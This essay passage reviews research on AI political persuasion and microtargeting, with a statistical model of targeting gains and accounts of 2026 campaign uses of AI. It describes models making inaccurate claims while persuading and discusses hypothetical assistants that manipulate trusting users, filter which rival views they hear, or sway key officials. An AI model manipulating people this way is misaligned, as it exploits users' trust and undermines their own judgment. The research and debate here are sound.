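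*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the most precise estimate. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 British adults took part in its three studies, some more than once. Most talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

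Personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5 percent. The plausible range is 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the gain is probably real but small. It also fits the earlier experiments, since it lies within the plausible range for Hackenburg and Margetts and would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to put the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the prompt. Another was to fine-tune models on successful conversations paired with this data and nine further facts about the person, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

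The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. The main model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In half of the conversations, the reward model also saw the personal data. This resembles how Tappin and colleagues chose ads in their 2022 experiment, since the system learned from people's actual responses what works on whom.

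The reward model might be expected to make personal data more useful, but the results are mixed. These are the points that personal data added:

| Models | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (second study) | −0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (third study) | 0.77 | 0.35 |

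A weighted average of the four rows suggests that personal data added about 0.3 points more with the reward model than without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the gain from personal data did not exceed 1 point under any method. The estimates are all within that limit, but some of their plausible ranges extend to about 2 points.

None of the large experiments gave a model people's Big Five scores. They used demographic facts, political views and stated reasons, so they don't directly test psychographic data. The earlier experiment compared ChatGPT's personality-matched ads for a trip to Rome with a generic ad, but it was far smaller and measured only how much people said they would spend.

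### What helped more than personal data

The same British studies measured several other ways of making models more persuasive:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to an open model | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to a company's finished model | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning an open model on persuasive conversations | 0.3 |
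| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |

The gain from fine-tuning was not statistically significant. The estimate for computing power comes from a trend across all the models, and the trend was not reliable among companies' finished models alone. Developers trained those models differently after the initial stage, which can matter more than size. For example, the two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differed by 3.5 points.

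According to the paper's abstract, further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. That figure matches the result for the smallest Llama model, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points with the reward model. For companies' finished models, the reward model increased persuasion only slightly more than personal data did.

These figures also depend on how much the researchers changed each factor. Training a model with ten times the computing power is very expensive, while adding a few personal facts to a prompt costs almost nothing. A campaign that already has those facts could reasonably use them to gain an extra half point, but the results give it much less reason to pay for a large database, especially since it could gain 2.3 points by changing the instructions.

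The instruction to use evidence seems to have worked by getting models to make more factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. Across instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The effect of personal data was about as large as the increase associated with one and a half extra claims.

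Many of those claims were false. When the researchers told this model to use evidence, the share of its claims that their checks rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

Some other instructions, which asked the model to work with the person's own outlook, did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Presenting the position in terms of the person's moral values lowered the effect by 0.8 points. Drawing out the person's views before arguing, as canvassers do, lowered it by 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may still work well when humans use them, perhaps because people see AI as less empathetic.

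### Does answering someone's reasons count as knowing them?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Caffier and colleagues describe these conversations as personalised and report that belief fell by about 20 percent among 2,190 people, an effect that lasted two months. A person who started at 80 on a 100-point belief scale would end at 64 after a 20 percent fall.

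Under a broad definition this is microtargeting, but the model used very different information from what Cambridge Analytica collected. It learned people's reasons by asking, as any human opponent could, and needed no data from before the conversation. Someone's age, shopping habits and neuroticism score would not reveal that he doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave.

The 20 percent figure also doesn't show how much it helped the AI to know why each person believed the theory. The comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, so the figure measures the effect of the whole argument. Separating out the effect of knowing those reasons would require a group in which the AI argued against the same theory without being told them.

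Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary political issues by putting people's written reasons for their views into the prompt. This increased GPT-4o's persuasive effect by 0.62 points in conversations covering hundreds of issues, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 1.01. It had no detectable effect for any group of models in an earlier set of conversations about ten issues.

However, models that weren't given the written reasons could still learn them during the conversation. If someone says she opposes a new railway because of the cost, the model can respond to that even if it hasn't read her explanation. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of knowing people's reasons in advance, which may be much smaller than the benefit of being able to respond to them at all.

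The advantage of conversation over a single message may not measure that larger value, because it has other possible causes. A nine-minute conversation contains more arguments than a 200-word message, and people may pay more attention when they have to reply. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, although their study could have detected one of 3 points. Their conversations were short, covered only two issues and used an older model, any of which might explain why they found none.

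Knowing a person's stated reasons may also matter more for conspiracy theories than for ordinary politics. Many people oppose a tax for the same few reasons, so a good generic message will probably address them, but a conspiracy theorist's evidence can be much more specific to that person.

### Hidden signals and newer models

*Sensed but Not Told*, the November 2026 paper, tested the effect of giving a chatbot physiological data, which questionnaires don't provide. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the model their heart rate and pupil size. People rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in those conversations. Over the whole study, including conversations after they had learned about the sensors, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards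 the chatbot's side when it had the data (plausible range 0.06 to 1.07).

These effects are large, but the data may not have caused them. When the chatbot received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Without the measurements, it didn't get those instructions either. It also asked questions in about 68 percent of its replies when it had the data, compared with 92 percent when it did not, so it may have been more persuasive simply because it made its case instead of asking questions. The researchers could have tested whether the data mattered by keeping the instructions and giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate.

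This experiment and the one on toxic comments appeared in 2026 but used models from 2023. The newest models in the comparisons above are GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. None of the comparisons used the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show how well those models use personal data.

AI has become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. But this comparison doesn't measure how much more persuasive AI would be if it knew more about its audience.

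The British studies offer slight evidence that better models gain more from personal data. For models without extra persuasion training, their combined published estimates show a gain of about 0.5 points for companies' finished models and 0.1 for open ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups differ in more than ability.

Measuring a gain of half a point takes a very large experiment. The estimate of GPT-4o's 0.62-point gain used about 25,600 conversations and still had a margin of error of 0.4 points. With the same precision per conversation, only about 900 conversations with a current model, half of them with personal data, would usually be enough to detect a gain of 3 points.

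## Why might detailed knowledge of each person add little?

Personal data helps a sender only when it shows that someone would respond better to a message other than the one that works best on average. If one message works much better on average than the others, weak predictions about individuals rarely justify switching. Even perfect predictions add little if people react to the messages in much the same way. A simple model illustrates how these limits work together, but its numbers are not estimates of what any campaign achieved.

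### A model of the targeting gain

Suppose a campaign has *K* finished messages. The effect of message *m* on person *i* is

*e(m, i)* = *μ* + *a(m)* + *d(m, i)*

Here *μ* is the effect of a typical message, *a(m)* is how much better or worse than typical message *m* is on average, and *d(m, i)* is how far person *i*'s reaction to it departs from that average. The *a*s have a standard deviation of *s*, the *d*s have a standard deviation of *σ*, and all of them are independent and follow bell curves. The campaign has tested its messages and knows each *a*. It can only predict the *d*s, and its predictions have a correlation of *ρ* with the true values.

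If the average effects of a campaign's *K* messages are drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, sending everyone the best message beats picking one at random by an average of *cs*, where *c* depends on *K*. *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives *c* as about 1.54 for *K* = 10.

A campaign that targets picks, for each person, the message with the largest sum of *a* and predicted *d*. Good predictions stay close to the average when the evidence is weak, so their standard deviation is only *ρσ*. The sums then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *ρ*²*σ*²), and picking the largest gives *c* times that. Subtracting what the best single message already achieves leaves

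targeting gain = *c*(√(*s*² + *ρ*²*σ*²) − *s*)

If a campaign has ten messages, their average effects might vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and each message's effect might also vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Sending everyone the message that works best on average would then add an expected 0.77 points over a random message. Choosing the best message for each person would add a further 0.03 points if the correlation between predicted and actual personal differences were 0.3, and 0.32 points if the predictions were perfect.

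The gain is so small when *ρ* is 0.3 because the best message beats the second best by 0.27 points on average. With that gap, the campaign would expect the second-best message to work better on only about one person in ten. Even for those people, the gap reduces the gain from switching messages.

These effects were measured in a survey, and Hewitt and colleagues expect ads to have much smaller effects in a real campaign. If the effects shrank a hundredfold, for example, sending the best of the ten messages instead of a random one would win about 77 extra votes per million people, and targeting at *ρ* = 0.3 would add about 3.

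### Better profiles raise only one number

A more detailed profile can raise *ρ*, up to a maximum of 1. While *ρ* is low, doubling it roughly quadruples the gain, so better data becomes more valuable as predictions improve. But in this example, even a perfect profile adds less than half as much as finding the campaign's best general message.

*ρ* is also easy to overestimate, because it measures how well the campaign predicts reactions to messages, not how well it knows the person. Suppose the campaign's estimates of a trait correlate at 0.4 with people's true scores, which is typical of personality prediction. The trait correlates at 0.3 with how people's reactions depart from the average. If the estimates predict reactions only through the trait, *ρ* is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and targeting adds about 0.006 points. Measuring the trait perfectly would raise *ρ* only to 0.3.

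Theories about which messages suit which people may not help much either. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) examined techniques such as moral reframing, which means wording an argument to suit a group's values. The differences that theory predicted between groups did not appear reliably across issues. But one message could be, on average, many times as effective as another with the same aim.

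### More messages help slowly

A campaign with more messages is more likely to have a good one for each person, but *c* grows slowly with the number of messages. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for *c* that yields about 2.5 for 100 messages, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. With a million messages and *ρ* at 0.3, targeting would add 0.11 points, about three times as much as with ten messages.

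The best single message improves by the same proportion, because *c* multiplies both terms in the formula. Whatever the number of messages, targeting adds about 4 percent to the benefit of finding the best general message when *ρ* is 0.3, and 41 percent when *ρ* is 1. Writing messages cheaply therefore helps a campaign as much, in proportion, without personal data as with it, provided the campaign can work out which of its messages is best.

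### Large gains need people to differ greatly

The most important number is *σ*, which measures how much people differ in what moves them. These are the targeting gains in percentage points for ten messages, with *s* still at 0.5:

| *σ* | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
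| 2 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 2.40 |

A poor profile is worth more when *σ* is 2 than a perfect one is when *σ* is 0.5. More data about individuals can't raise *σ* for a given set of messages, but a campaign can raise it by making messages that divide people more.

A larger spread in general quality, *s*, reduces the gain from targeting. Hewitt and colleagues estimated *s* at 1.42 points for ads in the 2018 races. If *σ* is 0.5, the best of ten such ads would beat a random one by 2.2 points, and perfect targeting would add only 0.13. For the 2020 presidential ads, *s* was 0.34. With the same *σ*, the best of ten would beat a random one by 0.52 points, and perfect targeting would add another 0.41.

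An experimenter can therefore make targeting look more valuable by choosing ads of similar strength, as Jacobs-Harukawa did with five anti-Biden ads. With five messages, *ρ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.5, the formula gives a gain of 0.17 points if all the messages are equally good on average, but only 0.03 points if *s* = 0.5.

In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, targeted ads had 1.7 times the effect of the best single ad and three times that of an arbitrary one. For the calculation to produce those ratios, the predictable part of people's differences (*ρσ*) would have to be about 2.4 times *s*. That is plausible if Democrats and Republicans are convinced by quite different arguments for the same policy, but it is far from the example of equal spreads.

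### What campaigns lose in practice

The formula assumes that the campaign knows exactly how well each message works on average. Real tests are noisy, and they get noisier when a campaign divides its test audience into groups. The campaigns that Hewitt and colleagues studied typically tested each ad on about 350 to 720 people.

Suppose a campaign shows each of its ten ads to 700 people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points even after it adjusts for their politics. If it sorts the people into 16 groups, only about 44 people in each group see each ad. Each group's average for an ad has a standard error of 3 points, six times the size of the differences the campaign is looking for. Even if the groups captured every real difference between people, *ρ* would be only about 0.16.

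To raise *ρ* to 0.7, the campaign would need about 1,500 people for every combination of ad and group, or 246,000 in total. At $2.50 per person, the price Hewitt and colleagues use, this would cost about $615,000 for a targeting gain of 0.17 points. Testing the ten ads on 1,500 people each, without dividing them into groups, would cost about $38,000 and find a general message 0.54 points better than a random one. A statistical model that estimates each attribute's effect separately would need fewer people than testing all 16 groups, but it would miss effects that depend on combinations of attributes.

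Next, the campaign has to get each message to the right person. In Acronym's 2020 campaign for Biden, Facebook found accounts for only about 60 percent of the targeted voters. Aggarwal and colleagues checked the matches by surveying people and comparing the ages they gave with those in the voter file. The ages agreed for 81 to 82 percent of people overall, but for only 59 to 64 percent of younger voters, which suggests that some of the accounts belonged to someone else.

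People respond less, on average, to a message chosen for a stranger than to the best general message. If a fifth of the matched accounts belong to the wrong person, the gain from otherwise perfect targeting falls from 0.32 points to 0.21. The average gain over the whole list, including the 40 percent whom the campaign can't find, is 0.13 points.

Attributes such as party, religion and neighbourhood also tend to go together, so each adds less new information. If one attribute gives a *ρ* of 0.3, adding an equally informative but unrelated one raises it to 0.42. If the two have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, *ρ* rises only to 0.34, and adding more attributes like these could never raise it above 0.39. This may partly explain why, as MIT News reported, Tappin and colleagues found that one attribute worked as well as several.

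### Where the model could be wrong

In the model, a person's reactions to different messages are unrelated, but someone who responds strongly to one ad may respond strongly to most of them. Hewitt and colleagues found some evidence that ads persuade independents more than partisans on average. If independents respond more to every ad, knowing who is independent helps a campaign decide whom to contact, but not which ad to show them.

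Military psychologists studied the same problem when assigning recruits to jobs. In a chapter of *Building a Joint-Service Classification Research Roadmap*, a report for the American armed forces, Paul Sticha describes a formula that Brogden published in 1959. In this formula, the gain from assigning people to the jobs that suit them equals the accuracy of the predictions, times √(1 − *r*), times a function that rises slowly with the number of jobs. Here *r* is the correlation between a person's predicted performance in different jobs. The formula has the same form as the model above when no message is better than the others overall.

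If reactions to different messages have a correlation of 0.8, only 45 percent of the variation, or √(1 − 0.8), is useful for choosing between them. Perfect targeting in the original example would then add 0.07 points instead of 0.32. Sticha reports a similar problem with the US Army's aptitude tests, which predicted job performance well. A formula developed for one job worked nearly as well for others, so the tests were little help in deciding which job a recruit should do.

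Small gains can still be worthwhile at a large enough scale. In simulations, better use of the tests raised average performance by about 0.15 standard deviations. One illustrative calculation put the value of that gain to the Army at $260 million a year.

Targeting is more valuable when each person reacts to different messages in opposite ways. For example, an ad praising gun control may win over people whom an ad praising gun rights would repel. With two messages that draw exactly opposite reactions from each person, perfect targeting adds 0.21 points instead of 0.12. This advantage is mostly limited to small sets of messages, because ten messages can't all be opposites of one another.

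The model also simplifies by covering only a single message. If the effects of a series of messages add up, the gain from targeting grows, but so does the gain from good general messages, and their ratio stays the same. A persuader who learns from each reaction can increase the gain from targeting relative to general messages, because *ρ* rises along the way. The model would fail more seriously if an early message changed how someone responded to later ones, since a persuader could then plan a sequence for each person that had more effect than the same messages would have separately.

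There is little evidence on whether such effects build up. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks after they received either one or three messages about climate change. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) ran experiments in which some people watched as many as six videos. Dropout rates varied with the number of videos assigned, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Neither study tested messages chosen for each individual.

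The model may be least realistic for messages written for one person. It assumes a fixed set of messages whose effects on different people follow a bell curve. With *σ* at 0.5, a message that moved one person 5 points more than it moved the average person would be ten standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible under the model. But a message about the closure of the clinic that treats someone's daughter might move that person this much, while meaning nothing to almost everyone else. Such a message would never do best in a test on the general public, and a campaign would not think to write it without knowing about the daughter.

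A language model could write messages tailored to each person if it had the right information. GPT-4's tailored messages had no clear advantage over generic ones in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* or *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, but the model was given mostly general facts about each person, such as age and party.

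## Is this history a fair guide to what AI could do?

The record of microtargeting gives good reason to doubt that a detailed profile will make a single message much more persuasive. It is a poor guide to what an assistant could do if someone consulted it every day for a year, because no campaign has had that kind of contact with voters. It also doesn't show whether AI could persuade people strongly while knowing very little about them. The American midterms of November 2026 did little to answer these questions, since campaigns mostly used AI to make cheap ads for broad audiences.

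### Why sceptics trust the precedent

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, trace the fear of personalised AI messages back to the stories about Cambridge Analytica. They see the same pattern in the warnings before the 2024 elections, when one commentator predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In their review of those elections, AI mattered much less than older problems such as politicians' willingness to lie. Their view deserves more credit because they held it before the elections. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they argued that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation were overblown.

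Simon and Altay argue that the main limit on persuasion is the audience. Voters often form party loyalties early in life, and they check new claims against what they already know and whom they trust. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news and tended to err by doubting true news. If people are this hard to persuade, a better profile of them won't remove the main obstacle.

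Persuaders also compete for attention with other messages and with entertainment, and their opponents can buy the same tools. If both sides become equally persuasive, much of the advantage cancels out.

People who worry about AI persuasion accept much of this. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Barnes (2021) calls the impact of social-media persuasion "probably overblown". She argues that our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks. She also notes that only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She disagrees with the sceptics about how closely future AI will resemble a campaign.

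Past false alarms and exaggeration by salesmen are also not much reason to doubt the evidence that language models can change opinions. That evidence includes randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people, whereas Cambridge Analytica never published an experiment.

### Months of conversation

An ad lasts seconds, but an AI system could talk with every voter for hundreds of hours. Barnes argues that a lack of personalised time limits persuasion, because nobody can afford to have a likeable, well-informed person talk with each voter for that long. She thinks the effect of an AI doing so might be comparable to that of an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

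Barnes describes two ways this could happen. A companion bot could form an emotional bond with someone over several months. An assistant bot could be right so often about everyday matters that its user also trusts it on questions they can't check, and lets it summarise the news. That would weaken the sceptics' point about rivals, since the assistant would control which rivals its user heard from. In 2021 she gave each kind of bot a 30 percent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort. She called these numbers "very made-up".

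Regular contact could also solve the problem of fading effects. In one experiment Kalla and Broockman reviewed, television ads lost their effect within a week. Barnes points out that an assistant wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as the person trusted it enough to come back before the effect wore off.

Simon and Altay reply with research on couples. If long, close contact made political persuasion easy, partners should convert each other, but there is limited evidence that they do. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them. Couples may become slightly more alike over time, but this could be because they share circumstances such as income, children or buying a home, rather than because they persuade each other. Simon and Altay also cite Acronym's 2020 campaign, which showed people hundreds of ads over eight months and had very small effects.

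Couples are a clever comparison but a weak test of what AI could do. Partners who agreed from the start have little to persuade each other of, and few of them are trying to win votes. By contrast, people may choose an AI assistant because it is good with spreadsheets, without knowing or caring about its political leaning. Seeing hundreds of ads also differs from having a conversation. Still, the research on couples makes it hard to believe that closeness and time alone are enough to change someone's party.

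An assistant might also reinforce its user's opinions instead of changing them. Simon and Altay think AI systems are likely to match the views of the people they talk to. Barnes expects something similar if companies train their systems on customer feedback, because customers reward answers they like. A study that counted only people who changed sides would miss this effect.

The conversations in the large British experiments on language models lasted nine minutes on average. To test the effect of longer contact, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to assistants that differed only in their slant on a few issues, then compare the volunteers' opinions six months later. The volunteers would have to agree to this in advance, which might put them on their guard.

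### A letter for every voter

The campaigns in earlier experiments chose among a few finished ads, while a language model can write a new message for each person. David Kloiber, a candidate in the 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Kentucky, tried this on tens of thousands of voters.

Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* reports that Kloiber's software gathered facts about each voter, such as their job, neighbourhood and voting history, from voter files and the web. An AI app then wrote a letter in his style that connected those facts to one of a handful of bills he planned to introduce. Diane Arnson Svarlien, a translator of Greek tragedy, received a letter praising her work on Euripides and the book giveaway programme she runs. She recognised it as AI-written at once and was "kind of tickled", but still planned to choose between two other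 candidates.

Other voters were less amused, including a man whose letter thanked his wife for her service as a nurse, though she had never been one. Some recipients called the letters creepy, though Kloiber said most of the complaints he checked were about letters that mentioned only the person's street and recent voting. Others wrote to thank him. He won 3,041 votes, or 4.5 percent, according to Branch Politics' *Kentucky US Representative, District 6, Democratic Primary*.

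This doesn't show that the tailoring failed, because Kloiber was already behind and no comparison group received a single well-written letter addressed to everybody. The letters also used personal details, but not necessarily arguments suited to the recipient. Mentioning Euripides shows a voter that the sender looked her up, but gives her no particular reason to vote for Kloiber. The policies were chosen from a short list, much as the ads were in earlier campaigns.

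The costs are more informative. Generating the letters used about $500 of energy, while the whole mailing cost a little under $50,000. If the writing had been free, the campaign would have saved only about 1 percent, not counting the unpaid work of building the app. This supports one of Simon and Altay's objections, that AI makes personalised messages cheaper to write but not to deliver.

### What people tell a chatbot

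A list of someone's Likes shows their tastes, but their chats with an AI assistant may also reveal their debts, a quarrel with a sister and their reasons for distrusting a hospital. Simon and Altay doubt that this extra detail will help campaigns much. They argue that chat data also has gaps and goes out of date, that AI companies are unlikely to share it or let campaigns target their users, and that the law in many countries would forbid this anyway.

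These are good reasons to think that a political party won't get the data. They don't apply to the company that runs the assistant, or to the assistant itself, which can use what it remembers without passing it to anyone. Simon and Altay accept that they can't rule out manipulation by AI companies. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts and think a political and legal backlash would follow.

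Most chatbot conversations contain little about politics. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18 percent of the queries in his collections of conversations were political (reported in Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). Users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. In a Pew survey, only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

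But a persuader may not need political chats. Someone's story about a medical bill could be more useful for an argument about health insurance than their stated party. Researchers could test this by having a model try to persuade people using several months of either their own real chats or a stranger's, then comparing how far their opinions moved. If people's own chats worked no better than a stranger's, the personal detail would not be helping.

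### Feedback on what works

David Rand told MIT News that campaigns rarely learn whom they have persuaded, while sellers can see who buys. An AI system in a conversation gets a reaction to every argument within seconds.

That feedback could also be cheap to collect. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations and then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model, which made companies' finished models only slightly more persuasive. Their result doesn't show whether so much more data would add a lot or almost nothing.

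Barnes also sees a flaw in this kind of training. People may not believe what they say just after a conversation, or may not believe it for long. Follow-up surveys would help, as would observing people's later behavior, which is easier for a system to do if they use it regularly.

Advertisers' experience suggests that even good feedback may not produce large effects. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of brand advertising in which a 1 percent increase in ad spending raised short-term sales by about 0.12 percent on average. But those data end in 2004, when few advertisers could trace a purchase to the person who had seen the ad. Online ads with a "buy" button would be a fairer comparison, since sellers can quickly test one version against another. Even then, sellers who learn which version sells more don't know how many people would have bought the product without seeing either.

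### People in key positions

Election studies average over thousands of voters, but some decisions depend on a single person, such as a judge, a minister or the engineer who approves access to a computer system. Barnes suggests that persuasion can achieve at least as much as the most charismatic humans could with plenty of data on their target and plenty of time. A campaign wouldn't put that much effort into persuading an ordinary voter, but someone might to persuade a minister.

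A small effect on an important person is still a small effect. If an argument makes a minister one percentage point more likely to approve a contract, it will change the decision about once in a hundred attempts. The worry therefore depends on large effects on particular people, which an average can hide. An average effect of one point could mean that everyone became one point more likely to agree, or that one person in a hundred went from certain refusal to certain agreement. In the second case, detailed knowledge of individuals would be very valuable if it showed who that person was or which argument would work on them.

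On the other hand, ministers have advisers, and opposing lobbyists also meet them. A persuader with only one target also can't learn by trying arguments on thousands of similar people. Averages over voters can't show how much an AI could sway an official's decision, but researchers could test this by asking experienced procurement officers to choose between bids with help from an AI adviser that favours a randomly chosen bidder.

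### Strong persuasion does not require a profile

Discussions of AI influence often combine the claim that AI will be very persuasive with the claim that it will persuade through detailed models of individuals. The second claim could be false even if the first is true.

Suppose one AI system moves opinions by 20 points when it makes the same case to everyone, and by 21 when it uses personal data to tailor its case to each person. Another moves them by 1 point without tailoring and 2 points with it. Someone who looked only at the proportional gain from personal data would worry more about the second system, because its effect doubles, even though the first is far more powerful.

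The results from Hackenburg and colleagues look more like the first system, on a smaller scale, since personal data added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points. This is evidence that profiles don't play a large role, at least in short conversations, but the same experiments are among the best evidence that AI can persuade.

Most of the research on microtargeting concerns the second claim. The exception is field research, which bears on the first and has found that campaign contact does little to change votes. But that research measured the effects of ads, mail and conversations with canvassers, so it can't show what a much better persuader would achieve.

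Sceptics have separate arguments against the first claim. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers whether AI could do serious harm without any microtargeting. He thinks its impact on elections will probably remain limited, because deeply held political views are hard to change and people have little attention to spare. He also points out that researchers paid participants in the experiments to talk to the AI, and that it is unclear whether people would do so unpaid.

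Response rates to political texts support his point about attention. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Marty Santalucia, whose company Vector Political sells AI texting to campaigns, says that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a campaign that texts 1,000 people will have exchanges that long with 5 to 20 of them. Attention is less of a problem for an assistant that people already use, although they may not want to discuss politics with it.

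The distinction also matters for regulation. The EU's limits on using personal data for political ads are aimed at targeting, so they would do little to restrain a chatbot that gave everyone the same very persuasive argument, or one that learned people's objections only as they raised them.

### What campaigns used AI for in 2026

In the 2026 midterms, campaigns used AI mainly to make content. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads.

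Many of the best-known ads were jokes for a general audience. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton released a video of his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. In an Ohio ad, an artificial Sherrod Brown turned up uninvited at a birthday party and ate the leftover cake. In *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, Rahmanan (2026) suggests that getting people to watch and share such ads had become as important as changing their minds. Unlike microtargeting, that strategy needs a wide audience.

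Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Election results are no better a measure of AI ads' effects than they were of Cambridge Analytica's, so his win doesn't establish the claim in Javaid's (2026) headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. He might have won by more without the deepfakes, or by less, since FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) mentions evidence that AI ads can be counterproductive.

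Campaigns also used AI to study groups of voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using a platform called Aaru, which simulates an area's voters with AI agents. Campaigns can poll these agents or use them to predict how voters will respond to an ad. If the predictions are accurate, campaigns can cheaply find the best general message without profiling any real individual. Meanwhile, some Democrats were getting advice on how to influence what ordinary chatbots tell people about candidates. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that one study urged campaigns to post clearer material on specific issues online, where chatbots could find it for anyone who asked.

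Apart from Kloiber's letters, the clearest example of individual tailoring was text messaging. A company called Convos offered campaigns chatbots trained on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had signed up roughly half that number. By the end of October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns texted voters this way. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, ran one of these campaigns, although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

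These chatbots adapt to what a voter asks, as a good canvasser would, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they rely on personality profiles. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The scale was also modest. By July, Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

But the chatbots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to plan later messages. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) expects the data from this election to help aim future ads at "hyper-specific audiences". Cambridge Analytica promised similar targeting based on Facebook Likes. What voters say worries them is probably more useful than their Likes, but a campaign would still have to compare the targeted ads with its best general ad to know whether the targeting was worth the effort.
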